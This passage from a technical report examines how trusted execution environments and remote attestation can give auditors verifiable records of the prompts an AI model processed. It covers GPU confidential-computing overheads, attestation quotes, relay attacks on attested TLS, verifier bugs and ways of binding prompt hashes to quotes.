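The connections between GPUs are more exposed. A model too big for one GPU runs on several, which exchange intermediate results over links called NVLink. The H100 leaves this traffic unencrypted for speed, even in the mode NVIDIA added later for using several GPUs in one confidential virtual machine. Someone who could intercept the links might read the traffic or change it. Changing it would alter the model's computation even though the first GPU had received exactly the recorded tokens. This risk is remote for an auditor facing a dishonest operator in a guarded data center, but an inspector facing a state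 should assume that such an attack is possible.

Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, encrypts NVLink. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) found that this encryption reduced bandwidth between B200 GPUs by 10 to 18 percent. It is less clear whether Blackwell also encrypts its memory. Chrapek and colleagues write that the B100 does, but they were unable to test one. Asad and Grunseid's introduction refers to encrypted data in GPU memory, but their detailed list of what the hardware encrypts includes only the link to the processor, the command channel and NVLink. Asad and Grunseid also took NVIDIA's security guarantees as given and measured only their effect on performance.

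### What the protection costs

An operator might leave the model outside the TEE because protecting it seems too slow. The two benchmarks suggest that this is rarely a good reason on recent hardware. Chrapek and colleagues supplied the first three rows of the table, and Asad and Grunseid the rest:

| Hardware | Model | Load | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGX, one Xeon Gold 6530 | Llama2 7B | Batch size 6 for throughput, 1 for latency | 4.8–6.2% |
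| TDX, same processor | Llama2 7B | Same | 5.5–10.7% |
| One H100 NVL | Llama2 7B | Range of batch and input sizes | 4.4–7.5% |
| One B200, standard software | Qwen3-8B | 16–64 requests at once | 34–39% |
| One B200, patched software | Qwen2.5-72B | 1–32 requests at once | Under 1% |
| Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters) | 32 requests at once | 1.5% |
| Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 | 32 requests at once | 3.6% |

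The large penalty in the fourth row comes from the serving software. Normally, the server copies each new token back from the GPU while the GPU works on the next step. In confidential mode, the standard software has to wait for every copy, so the GPU sits idle. The patched version avoids most of the delay by moving the copying to a separate worker.

Each command the processor sends to a B200 also takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. With Qwen3.5-9B and a batch size of 8, the serving program vLLM sends about 185 commands per step, which adds roughly 2.3 milliseconds to a step that otherwise takes 4.5. Throughput fell from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second. Bundling the commands into one recorded sequence removes nearly all of this delay, and larger batches spread it over more users.

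Chrapek and colleagues found that, for small batches and short prompts, a confidential H100 could cost up to twice as much per token as a processor with TDX. An evaluator testing a small model on a few hundred questions may therefore not need a GPU.

### When only the logger fits

Many data centers still have older GPUs, such as NVIDIA's A100, that lack a confidential mode. Their operators can put the logger in a TEE and leave the model on an ordinary GPU server.

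In the earlier "Greet me" chat, the logger receives the encrypted request, builds the token list, signs its hash and forwards the list to the GPU server. The operator's software on that server can then replace "Greet me" with another request, run the model and send the answer back. The logger adds a hash of the answer to the record and signs again. Both signatures are valid, but the record pairs the user's prompt with an answer to a different one. The signatures show which tokens left the TEE, but nothing in the record shows which tokens the model processed.

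A record made at Venice's gateway would have the same weakness unless the router and the model server behind it were also protected and attested. The logger still helps against a careless provider and makes later edits to the log easier to detect. It gives much less protection against an operator willing to write a few lines of code to swap the prompt.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an intermediate arrangement, which they warn "is not airtight", in which the processor or hypervisor gives the TEE exclusive access to an ordinary GPU. The operator's software cannot reach the GPU, but data passing between the TEE and the GPU is unencrypted. The GPU must also isolate its own memory and switch off its debugging features.

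The TEE can also check the GPU's arithmetic. Slalom, which Chrapek and colleagues cite, sends the large matrix multiplications to an untrusted GPU and verifies the results with a probabilistic test. Suppose the TEE asks for the product of two matrices, A and B, and the GPU returns C. The TEE picks a random column r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr. If C is wrong, the two differ at least half the time, so a wrong answer has less than one chance in a million of passing 20 rounds. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, 20 rounds take about 1 billion multiplications, compared with 69 billion to compute the product by the standard method.

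If every step passed, the TEE could confirm that the GPU had worked on the recorded prompt, whoever controlled the GPU. But the test needs exact arithmetic, and GPUs round their results. The TEE also has to do all the other steps of the model itself. Chrapek and colleagues note that this kind of work has covered only models simpler than language models.

The table below compares what the designs guarantee when they work as intended. Availability means the system keeps running and responding. The operator controls the power supply and the network, so they can always stop a TEE before it answers a request or writes a log entry.

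| Design | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGX enclave | Other software can't read the enclave, and its memory is encrypted | Other software can't change the enclave, but the operating system delivers its input | None |
| TrustZone | Normal-world software can't read secure memory; encryption depends on the device maker | Normal-world software can't change secure memory, but it can change a prompt from an ordinary app | None in TZ-LLM or FlexServe |
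| Confidential virtual machine (TDX, SEV-SNP) | The hypervisor can't read private memory, which is encrypted | The hypervisor can't change or swap private pages; software inside the machine can | None |
| Confidential virtual machine with H100 | Encrypted link to the processor; GPU memory is closed to the host but unencrypted; NVLink is readable | The GPU detects changes to data from the processor; some command headers and all NVLink traffic are exposed | None |
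| Confidential virtual machine with Blackwell GPU | As with the H100, plus encrypted NVLink; memory encryption unconfirmed | As with the H100, plus protected NVLink traffic | None |
| Logger in a TEE, ordinary GPU | The operator can read the prompt once it leaves the TEE | Covers the record, but not the model's input | None |

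## Remote attestation and the identity of the attested machine

A remote auditor can't see whether a chip isolates anything. They receive a quote, which is the machine's signed statement, and Premise 3 requires it to be genuine, fresh and from the machine that handled the request. The auditor can check that a quote is genuine just by following a chain of signatures. Tying the quote to the right machine is harder, and in 2026 researchers showed that several products built to do this can fail.

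RFC 9334, the internet standard for remote attestation, divides the work into roles. *TLS and TEEs*, an article by Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina about their platform Cocos AI, describes the main ones. The attester produces evidence about its state, the verifier evaluates the evidence, and the relying party acts on the result. An auditor who runs their own checking software is both verifier and relying party. The standard also covers endorsers, such as a chip maker that vouches for its chips, and parties that publish the expected measurements.

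In the "background-check" model, the attester sends its evidence to the relying party, who has a verifier check it. In the "passport" model, the attester takes its evidence to a verifier first and then shows the verdict to relying parties. The passport model is convenient for a service with many users, but an auditor should ask for the quote as well, because if the verifier's software has a bug, the evidence can't be rechecked from the verdict alone.

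### One attestation, step by step

Suppose the server from the "Greet me" chat runs in a confidential virtual machine on an Intel TDX processor. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, a system for attesting facts about language models, describe how such a machine produces a quote. With the verifier's checks added, the procedure has seven steps:

1. **Measurement.** As the hypervisor builds the virtual machine, the TDX module hashes the initial contents into a register called MRTD. This usually covers only the machine's firmware. As the machine starts, its software adds hashes of the operating system and other components to four more registers, the RTMRs. Each addition replaces the old value with a hash of the old value and the new item, so later software can't remove an item.
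2. **Local report.** The virtual machine passes 64 bytes of report data to the TDX module. The processor combines them with the measurements and computes a MAC, a checksum that depends on a secret inside the chip.
3. **Quoting enclave.** The hypervisor carries the report to the quoting enclave, a small SGX enclave written by Intel. This enclave checks the MAC, so it rejects a report that the hypervisor has altered.
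4. **Signature.** The quoting enclave signs the contents with its attestation key. The result is the quote.
5. **Certificate chain.** A second Intel enclave has certified the attestation key with a key specific to this processor. Intel has certified the processor's key, and the chain ends at Intel's root key, which the verifier already holds.
6. **Version and revocation checks.** The verifier downloads signed files from Intel. They list revoked certificates, the security status of each firmware version, and the identity of the genuine quoting enclave.
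7. **Comparison.** The verifier compares the MRTD and the RTMRs with the expected values and checks the report data.

An SGX enclave requests its local report directly from the processor, and the remaining steps are nearly the same. The two kinds of quote contain these fields:

| Part of the quote | SGX | TDX |
|---|---|---|
| Header | Format version, type of signing key, vendor of the quoting enclave | Same, plus the type of TEE |
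| Platform version | Security version of the processor | Security versions of the TDX module and platform |
| Attested code | MRENCLAVE, 32 bytes | MRTD and four RTMRs, 48 bytes each |
| Related identities | Hash of the developer's signing key, product number, product version | Measurement and signer of the TDX module; owner and configuration values |
| Attributes | Debug setting and permitted processor features | Same |
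| Report data | 64 bytes | 64 bytes |
| Signature section | Signature, attestation public key, the quoting enclave's own signed report, certificates | Same |

The attributes are easy to overlook. If they allow debugging, the operator can read and change the protected memory, but the code measurement still matches the expected value.

### How other reports differ

In AMD's SEV-SNP, the security processor signs the report itself, without a quoting enclave, usually with a key called the VCEK. According to *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026), the firmware derives this key from secrets unique to the chip and from the firmware version. A machine with outdated firmware therefore signs with a different key than it would after an update. The report can also include a chip identifier. Cloud companies may use the VLEK instead, a key that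 doesn't identify the individual chip.

Cloud software can change what the fields mean. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, explains that on Microsoft's Azure the MRTD covers a layer of Microsoft software beneath the customer's operating system, but not the operating system itself. Measurements of the customer's system come from a virtual security chip that this layer manages.

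Amazon's Nitro produces a single signed document with a certificate chain to Amazon's root key and separate fields for a nonce, a public key and other data. The document is easy to check. However, Nitro has no hardware memory encryption of the kind Intel and AMD offer, and the engineer argues that Nitro doesn't count as a hardware TEE. Amazon controls both the machine and the root key, so an auditor who distrusts Amazon gains little from the signature.

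An NVIDIA GPU's signed report includes measurements of firmware and settings, along with the requester's nonce. The report doesn't identify the language model or the prompt, so the auditor needs the CPU's quote to learn which program controls the GPU.

A valid CPU quote and a valid GPU report don't prove that the two chips work together, because an operator could pair a quote from one server with a GPU report from another. In the design by Chantasantitam and colleagues, the virtual machine requests an attestation token for its own GPU and includes the token in the hash it places in the CPU's report data. Intel's signature chain then covers both. The verifier still has to trust the measured software to query the GPU that does the work, and the threat model excludes attackers who physically swap GPUs. On TDX and an H100, the system added less than 11 percent to the running time of common operations.

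Biderman, Narayan and Ré, in *Mind the Trust Gap*, built a chat prototype that checks an AMD processor and an H100 before the user sends anything. The joint check takes two to six seconds at the start of each chat. Their demonstration still required trust in Microsoft, because Azure ran closed-source virtual machine code. CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of CC* describes a similar test on Google Cloud with TDX and H100s. The test used verification services run by Intel and NVIDIA. Such services spare the auditor from writing complicated software but add another party to trust.

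### Phones

Key attestation on Android phones certifies a key instead of a running program. The secure world creates a key pair and issues a certificate for it, with a chain that normally leads to Google. The certificate contains the verifier's challenge and records where the phone keeps the key, whether the bootloader is locked, and which version of Android booted. It can also name the app that requested the key, but Android supplies that name, so a compromised Android system could falsify it.

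A phone vendor could certify the key behind FlexServe's response proofs in this way, and an auditor could then confirm that the key belonged to a real phone. That isn't enough for a prompt record, because the certificate doesn't contain a measurement of the model server in the secure world. The auditor would have to trust the vendor's account of that program.

Arm has defined a fuller format, the PSA attestation token, mainly for small connected devices. It contains a nonce, a device identity, and hashes of the software the device measured at startup. Another field shows whether the request for the token came from the secure or the normal world. Device makers decide whether to support the format.

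### What a valid quote establishes

If an Intel or AMD quote passes every check, the verifier can conclude that code with a given measurement was loaded on a chip that holds a certified key and runs a given firmware version, and that this code supplied the report data. However, an attacker who has stolen an attestation key can forge a quote that passes the same checks.

The quote doesn't cover what the code did after launch. Köpsell, Ruzhanskiy and colleagues (2025) describe attestation as a way to verify the initial state of a customer's software. If an intruder takes over the model server an hour after launch, the MRTD stays the same.

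A quote also doesn't show that the code is correct. The hardware certifies the measurement of a logger that drops every tenth prompt just as it certifies that of a correct logger. Somebody has to inspect the program, and the verifier needs a reliable way to check that the measurement came from the inspected version.

The quote also doesn't include the chip's location. Google publishes the firmware that its TDX machines use, and the engineer at Ritual notes that anyone can run the same firmware on a TDX machine in a basement. The resulting quote would look exactly like one from Google's data center.

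### Old quotes

An operator could save a quote from the approved server, then start an altered server and present the old quote. To prevent this replay, the verifier sends a nonce, a random number used only once, which the server has to include in the report data. A 32-byte nonce has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, so the operator can't prepare a quote for each one in advance.

The nonce must be unpredictable. Vulners' *Keylime has a hardcoded attestation challenge nonce that allows replay attacks* describes a version of Keylime, a tool for monitoring remote machines, that used a fixed nonce. Someone with full control of a monitored machine could save a good answer and reuse it, with its signatures still valid, after changing the machine's software.

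Stored prompts complicate this defense. An auditor who opens a log in March couldn't have chosen the nonce for a request in January. Chantasantitam and colleagues let whoever starts the operation supply the challenge, and the verifier checks the evidence later. But an operator who starts the operation also chooses the challenge. An auditor would have more reason to trust a nonce from the user, or one that includes a public random value published that day. A quote with the public value in its nonce could not have been produced before that value was published.

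### A genuine quote from another machine

A fresh nonce shows that a genuine machine answered recently, but not which one. In 2008 the computer scientist Bryan Parno described how an attacker could answer from a different machine, which he called a cuckoo attack. Suppose Alice wants to check her PC, which is infected with malware and contains a security chip that signs measurements of its software. The malware forwards her nonce to the attacker's clean PC, whose chip returns a valid answer. Alice concludes that her own computer is safe and types her password into it.

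A model evaluator faces the same problem over a network. They may verify a server that runs the approved model and then unknowingly send their test questions to a different server. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for proving which organization holds a machine, describes two attacks of this kind. In a diversion attack, the attacker steers the connection to another machine, which may be a genuine TEE in a place where they can tamper with the chip. In a relay attack, the attacker connects to the genuine server, obtains its quote, and presents it to the client over a separate connection.

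The usual defense is attested TLS, which adds a quote to TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. A toy version of the key exchange at the start of a TLS connection helps show what the quote must be tied to. The numbers 5 and 23 are public. The client picks a secret exponent, 6, and sends the remainder of 5⁶ divided by 23, which is 8. The server does the same with 15 and sends 19. The client then raises 19 to the power 6, the server raises 8 to the power 15, and after dividing by 23 both get the remainder 2, which is their shared secret. Real TLS uses numbers so large that an eavesdropper can't work out the exponents.

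An attacker in the middle can pick 13 and send 21 to both sides. The client then computes 18 and the server computes 7, and the attacker can compute both. The attacker can decrypt the client's prompt, read or change it, and encrypt it again for the server. If the server's quote covers only the client's nonce, the quote is valid in both connections. If it also covered the shared secret, the client would expect a quote for 18, receive one for 7, and stop.

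### The 2026 analysis of attested TLS

Muhammad Usama Sardar, a researcher at TU Dresden, led two studies of these attacks. Both studies used ProVerif, a program that searches an abstract model of a protocol for attacks by someone who can read, alter and send any message on the network. Sardar's *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* reports diversion attacks on Intel's RA-TLS, which produces its evidence before the TLS handshake, and on a draft standard that produces it during the handshake. The handshake is the opening exchange in which the two sides agree on keys and the server proves its identity.

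In the second study, *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) focused on relay attacks against evidence produced during the handshake. They tested seven values that a server could put in the report data. The users named below come from the September 2026 account by Sardar and colleagues, but Meta's original design comes from the July presentation.

| Value in the report data | Named users |
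|---|---|
| Client's ordinary TLS nonce | Meta's original design for its Private Processing service |
| Separate nonce for attestation | None |
| Early exporter, a value computed from the client's first message | None |
| Server's public key | None |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | None |
| Attestation nonce and server's public key | Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI, a demonstration by the Confidential Computing Consortium, and Meta's updated design |
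| Attestation nonce, early exporter and server's public key | A draft IETF standard |

SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) correctly reported that none of the seven prevented relays, but the attacks have different requirements. If the report data contains only a nonce, the attacker forwards it to a genuine server and puts the resulting quote in their own TLS certificate. This requires a position on the network but no stolen key.

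If the report data includes the server's public key, the attacker also needs the matching private key. In Cocos AI, the server makes a new key pair for each connection and signs the handshake with the private key. An attacker with a copy of that private key can sign their own handshake with the client and present the genuine quote, and the client's checks all pass. Sardar (2026), in *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*, states this condition and argues that the products give "a false sense of security" because their security depends entirely on one key.

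Sardar (2026), in *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS*, sets out a stricter test. For every quote, if a client accepts it in a connection with secret x and a server issues it in a connection with secret y, then x must equal y. In the toy example, 18 and 7 fail the test. The test has three levels, depending on which secret x and y stand for:

- Level 1 uses the shared secret from the key exchange.
- Level 2 uses the client's handshake key, which also depends on the complete opening messages from both sides.
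- Level 3 uses the key that encrypts the client's actual data, such as a prompt. It depends on the handshake up to the server's final message.

Level 3 implies level 2, which implies level 1. None of the seven values reaches even level 1. The researchers propose reaching level 2 by changing the message in which the server signs the handshake. They believe evidence sent during the handshake can't reach level 3 without breaking other properties of TLS, because the final key doesn't exist yet when the server produces the evidence.

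A relay attack vulnerability affects Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on both Intel and AMD hardware, according to CVEFeed's *CoCoS attested TLS is vulnerable to relay attacks*. Its severity is rated 7.5 out of 10. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697* confirms that an attacker must first extract the server's temporary private key, for example through physical access or a side channel.

That condition weakens the result for many audits. An attacker who can read a TLS key from protected memory may also be able to read the prompts there, and would then gain little from the relay. The relay is more useful to an attacker who has only the key. Sardar and colleagues point out that a server may generate predictable keys because its random numbers are poor, or because somebody copied a virtual machine along with the state of its random number generator. A flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors, CVE-2025-62626, could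 make an instruction return insufficiently random values while reporting success. The researchers don't claim that this flaw compromised any attested TLS product.

They also compare severity scores and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The comparison is shaky because it includes physical attacks that received no score, since Intel and AMD don't intend their chips to resist them.

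A relay can invalidate the entire result for an evaluator who sends live test questions, because the attacker can answer from a different model. It is somewhat less harmful to an auditor reading a log signed inside the genuine TEE, because it doesn't make the log wrong about which prompts reached the TEE. Those prompts may still differ from what the user sent.

### Repairs and disagreements

Miladinovic and colleagues accepted the findings and planned to adopt the level 2 fix. They maintain that their protocol is secure if the private key never leaves the TEE, but agree that the design shouldn't rely on a single assumption. The Confidential Computing Consortium archived its demonstration in July 2026, and the draft standard was withdrawn a day later. Edgeless Systems published an advisory on July 29. Privasys, another affected company, archived its handshake-based versions on September 4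 and moved to attestation after the handshake. Sardar and colleagues still listed Contrast and Meta's service as vulnerable that month. The security firm Trail of Bits had reviewed Meta's design earlier, without using formal methods, and missed the relay attack.

In a post-handshake design, the client and server first complete a normal TLS handshake. Both then compute an exporter, a value derived from the connection's secrets and messages, and the server's quote covers it. Usama and Tiru (2026) say their proposal binds the evidence to a fully authenticated endpoint this way. The attacker in the toy example would have one exporter with the client and another with the server, so the quote wouldn't match the client's exporter. The client must wait to send the prompt until it has checked the quote. In April, Sardar listed no known attacks on this approach, though the formal analysis was unfinished.

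Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) present a different approach, TLSLatch, in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*. TLSLatch attests that the server's half of the key exchange came from inside the protected machine. In the toy example, the quote would attest to 19, and the client would detect the mismatch because it had received 21. TLSLatch blocks outgoing traffic until the check succeeds. Existing applications and TLS software don't need changes, which makes TLSLatch attractive for model servers already in use.

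Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, argues that the flaw is in the protocol, not in the hardware or remote attestation. Van Lare, whose employer Anjuna sells confidential computing software, recommends attesting each TEE first, giving it a secret, and using that secret to set up the connection. This avoids attestation during the handshake, but Van Lare's claim that it makes diversion impossible is too strong, because a genuine chip in an attacker's laboratory can run the approved software, pass attestation and receive the secret. The secret must also reach the TEE safely, so the binding problem can return at that step.

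The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) set up a working group called SEAT to standardize attested TLS. The Internet Society's *New Working Groups* dates the group's charter to October 9, 2025. The charter, published on the IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)* page, calls for evidence that is fresh for each connection and for formal analysis alongside the design work. It also bars the group from modifying existing TLS messages. The level 2 fix changes one of those messages, so it appears to fall outside the charter.

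Progress has been slow. At a meeting in March 2026, seven people said they had read the latest proposal for attestation during the handshake and 19 said they hadn't, according to the minutes of the IETF's *SEAT Working Group meeting*. By late September, the IETF listed only a document on use cases as adopted by the group. Proposals for attestation during and after the handshake were both still circulating. Sardar co-wrote the leading post-handshake proposal, so he has a stake in the outcome, but other participants have independently reproduced the attacks.

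### Errors in the checking software

A sound protocol doesn't help if the verifier skips one of its checks. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-4820* (January 2026) describes such a bug, CVE-2026-22696, in dcap-qvl, a Phala library that checks SGX and TDX quotes. The bug has a severity of 9.3 out of 10.

The flaw affects step 6 of the procedure above. The library downloaded the file that identifies Intel's quoting enclave but didn't verify the file's signature or check that the quoting enclave's own report met the required conditions. An attacker could write a quoting enclave that signs whatever they like and forge an identity file that lists it as acceptable. The library would then accept a quote with any measurement the attacker chose, including that of an approved model server.

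The bug affected every deployment that used the library to verify SGX or TDX quotes. Version 0.3.9 checks the identity file's signature and the quoting enclave's signer, product number and security version. The faulty software runs on the verifier's side, so updating the model server would not have fixed the problem. Auditors can run the corrected checks on past quotes only if they kept the original quotes and Intel's signed files, not just a record that verification passed.

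Cocos AI published two advisories in August 2026 about similar mistakes, both with a severity of 9.1, higher than that of the relay flaw. Its AMD verification code could accept evidence whose report data was empty or missing, which defeats both the nonce and the link to a connection. An ordinary test with malformed quotes might have caught this. The Intel code could associate evidence with the wrong session.

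Different TEEs need different checking code, so there are more places for such errors. *TrustMee* (2026) provides verification components for SEV-SNP and TDX within one framework. An auditor could also run two independently written verifiers and investigate any quote for which their results differ.

### Which data center holds the chip

A proof of location would help against diversion, because an attacker with a genuine chip in a basement could no longer pass it off as one in a guarded data center. Azure and Nitro already provide something close to this, since Microsoft and Amazon each sign part of the evidence. The engineer at Ritual found no equivalent signature from Google for TDX or SEV-SNP machines.

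Intel has published a format for such statements, called Platform Ownership Endorsement. Each TDX quote contains or leads to an identifier for the physical platform. The company that runs the data center signs a statement that it controls the platform with that identifier, and the verifier checks that the identifier in the statement matches the one obtained from the quote. A factory reset of the platform's SGX keys creates a new identifier and invalidates the old endorsement. Any hosting company could issue these statements, but when the engineer wrote, Intel hadn't yet released the tools. Proof of Cloud instead relies on witnesses to link a machine to a cloud operator, even if the operator doesn't issue statements.

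*TEE Anchor* also ties a machine to an organization. It argues that if a trustworthy organization holds the machine and keeps attackers away from the hardware, they can't extract the keys needed for the relay attacks described above. The argument doesn't cover keys that leak through a software bug or poor random numbers, and it assumes that the organization is honest. If a model provider rents machines from a cloud company that the auditor trusts, the cloud company's signature is useful evidence, but a provider that owns the data center would be vouching for itself.

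Network delay can provide a rough check of the machine's location that doesn't rely on the operator's signature. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If an inspector's computer sends a challenge and receives a signed answer two milliseconds later, the signer is at most 200 kilometers away. The operator can't make a distant chip seem closer, because any added delay only increases this maximum distance. Slow signing weakens the test, since ten milliseconds of processing time add 1,000 kilometers to the possible distance. Even with fast signing, the test is too coarse to tell neighboring buildings apart.

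An inspector checking a state's machines therefore needs a list of chip identifiers from a source other than the host. Sardar and colleagues note that verifiers have no obvious way to obtain genuine identifiers. The inspector could record them during a visit and match later quotes against the list, but would still need seals or repeat visits to tell whether someone had moved the machines.

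## Binding a prompt to an attestation

A genuine quote from the right machine is not, by itself, evidence about a particular prompt, because an operator could attach it to any prompt in the log, whether or not the model processed that prompt. Premise 4 therefore requires a link between the quote and one specific record. The attested program writes this link into the quote's 64-byte report data field.

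### The hash in the quote

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) gives the construction in general form. A public program f takes an input x, and sometimes a secret input s, and returns a result r. It then computes d = Hash(x, r) and requests a quote with d in the report data. For a prompt record, f is the model server, x is the prompt (ideally the full token list defined earlier) and r is the answer. The hash includes the answer because an operator could otherwise attach a different answer to the prompt.

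The verifier receives x, r and the quote. They check the signature and its certificates, compare the measurement with that of f, and recompute d. Suppose everything matches for the prompt "Greet me" and the answer "Hello". The conclusion that f processed "Greet me" then follows in five steps:

1. The signature is valid, so a genuine TEE issued the quote, unless someone has stolen an attestation key.
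2. The measurement matches, so the program that supplied d was f.
3. According to its source code, f puts only one thing in the report data: the hash of an input it ran on and the output it produced.
4. The recomputed hash equals d, and nobody knows how to find two pairs with the same SHA-256 hash. The pair that f hashed was therefore "Greet me" and "Hello".
5. The TEE kept other software from interfering, so f did run on "Greet me" and return "Hello".

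Step 3 depends on someone reading f's source to check that it hashes the same prompt it gives the model. The hardware signs whatever 64 bytes it receives, so another program could run the model on "Insult me", hash "Greet me" and still get a valid quote. Its measurement would differ from f's, but that helps only if someone has checked f.

In *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) model an idealized TEE whose quotes automatically cover a program's input and output. With SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP, the program has to bind these to the quote itself. Xie and colleagues kept their own program, a protected relay between users and model companies, small enough to read, with 851 lines on its trusted path. When they planted ten violations of its security rules, one commercial coding agent found eight and another found all ten. This is encouraging for a small relay, but a model server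 such as vLLM is far larger.

In a confidential virtual machine, f has to mean the whole machine image. If another program on the image can request quotes, it can put any hash it chooses in the report data, and the measurement will still match. The person reading the source also has to check that no other program can do this.

The program also needs an unambiguous way to combine x and r. If it joined them end to end before hashing, the prompt "Say no" with the answer "thing" would produce the same hash as the prompt "Say nothing" with an empty answer. Hashing x and r separately, then hashing the two results together, avoids this. It also lets a provider show an auditor the prompt while revealing only the hash of a confidential answer.

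### Fitting the record into 64 bytes

A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes long, so the report data has room for two. The first could cover the exchange, and the second could cover the verifier's nonce and the model's hash. A verifier who knows the nonce and the approved model's hash could then check the second hash without reading the exchange.

Longer lists of hashes must themselves be hashed to fit. PAL*M, Chantasantitam and colleagues' system for attesting facts about language models, records the query, the tokenizer, the model and the response. Their four hashes take up 128 bytes, twice the available space, before adding the challenge and the GPU's attestation token. Hashing the whole list reduces it to 32 bytes. The verifier then needs every item, or its hash, to recompute the result. If an item and its hash are both missing, the quote is useless as evidence about the prompt.

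If outsiders can see the quotes, f should also add a long random number to each record before hashing it, as in a cryptographic commitment, so that they can't identify a short prompt by hashing guesses.

### A quote for each request or for a key

On Amazon's Nitro, Jin and colleagues measured 97.8 milliseconds to produce a quote and 5.1 milliseconds to verify it. For an evaluator with 500 test questions, producing a quote for each would add about 49 seconds. But a machine that produces quotes one at a time at this speed can make only about ten per second, so if 100 requests arrived every second, the backlog would grow by about 90 each second.

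Other hardware can be faster or slower. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) gives a time of about 4.4 milliseconds for an SEV-SNP report. The machine handled requests one at a time, so the last of ten simultaneous requests waited about 44 milliseconds, and throughput would be limited to roughly 227 reports per second. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports an average of 1.16 seconds to attest a TDX machine together with an H200 GPU.

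A busy service can instead attest a signing key once. When f starts, it generates a key pair inside the TEE and puts a hash of the public key in the report data of a quote. It then signs the hash of each exchange with the private key. The verifier checks the quote once, then checks an ordinary signature for each exchange.

Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, compared the two methods on a TDX machine with an H100. When several parties questioned a model about a private document, measuring and attesting the exchanges with hardware quotes added 0.07 to 0.13 percent to the running time. Using an attested signing key instead added 0.003 to 0.005 percent. Both overheads are tiny partly because each answer took at least ten seconds to generate and check.

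An attacker needs the attestation key to forge a record with its own quote, and the hardware vendor's design prevents f from accessing that key. If f signs the records instead, an attacker who copies f's private key could sign invented prompts on any computer, and the original quote would make them all appear genuine. The verifier therefore also has to trust that f generated its key inside the TEE, never exports it and signs only true records, and that nobody has extracted it since.

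The quote also dates from when f created the key. A nonce in the quote shows that it was fresh, but each record needs its own nonce to show when f signed it. Replacing the key often and rejecting records made after the key expires limit the damage from a leak.

Phala describes a commercial version of this design. The user's software sends a nonce, checks a quote that covers a set of keys, and checks when the set expires. It sends the request only over a connection tied to one of those keys. Each exchange gets a signed receipt with hashes of the request as the gateway received it and the response as the gateway returned it. The request hash therefore covers the messages before the chat template turns them into model input. The user may also have to retrieve the receipt quickly. When the reseller NanoGPT tested RedPill, a service whose receipts have the same fields, the receipts were gone within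 a day.

Ordinary software can verify the signature on a receipt under the IETF's *AIR v1* (2026), a version of Tsyrulnikov's draft receipt format. A forged receipt signed on a laptop could pass that check, so the draft also requires the verifier to check the TEE's evidence and the signing key's link to that evidence.

Duddu and He also describe a way to share one quote among many records. The program hashes each record, combines the hashes in pairs, and repeats this until only one hash, the root, remains. For four records with hashes A, B, C and D, the root is Hash(Hash(A, B), Hash(C, D)). The owner of record C receives D and Hash(A, B), recomputes the root and compares it with the one in the quote.

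In a batch of 1,024 records, each owner needs ten such hashes, or 320 bytes. No long-lived key is necessary, but users have to wait for the batch to close, and if the operator cuts the power before then, they get no proof.

### Four working systems

Researchers have built several systems that put hashes of a model's inputs or outputs under a TEE's signature. They cover different things:

| System | What the signature covers | Where the model runs |
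|---|---|---|
| *Attestable Audits* | Model, prompt, response and audit result | In the enclave |
| Jin and colleagues | Response and, in the full design, the user's prompt | Behind an outside company's interface |
| Duddu and He | Model, system prompt, private inputs and output | In the TEE, with a protected GPU |
| Chantasantitam and colleagues | Model, tokenizer, query, response and GPU token, plus the history of a chat session | In the TEE, with a protected GPU |

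The prototype in *Attestable Audits* runs Llama-3.1-8B, compressed to four bits per weight to save memory, in a Nitro enclave. The enclave first runs a safety benchmark on the model and publishes the result with a quote. When a user later sends a prompt, the enclave returns the answer with another quote, which ties the model, prompt and answer to the benchmark result. If the answer suggests the audit missed something, the user can take this evidence to a regulator.

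The tests used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the compressed model scored 51.4 percent, compared with 58.9 percent for a 16-bit version on an ordinary GPU. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens per second and the GPU produced 202. At the enclave's speed, a 98-millisecond quote would take less time than generating a single token.

*Attestable Audits* reports a cost 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but its detailed figures show that this ratio is for a CPU without an enclave. Per 100,000 tokens, the GPU cost $0.12, the CPU without an enclave cost $2.61, and the enclave cost $5.80, or about 48 times as much as the GPU. Much of that difference comes from using a CPU instead of a GPU, and confidential mode slowed an H100 by only a few percent in the tests described earlier, so a version with a protected GPU should be far cheaper.

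In the published pseudocode for the benchmark stage, the quote covers only hashes of the model and the benchmark, although the accompanying text says it covers the benchmark result. This is probably a slip in the listing, but in a real program it would let an operator publish any score beside a valid quote. A reader of f's source has to catch this kind of mistake.

Jin and colleagues wanted to let users check that an AI agent's developer had run a promised guardrail, a filter that screens requests and answers. Their f is a wrapper that contains the guardrail, and the developer's private agent is the secret input s. They changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the quote in 100, and the response in another 100. Verification caught every change, but no trial altered the prompt. Hashes and signatures should catch such changes, so the tests mainly show that the software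 performs its checks correctly.

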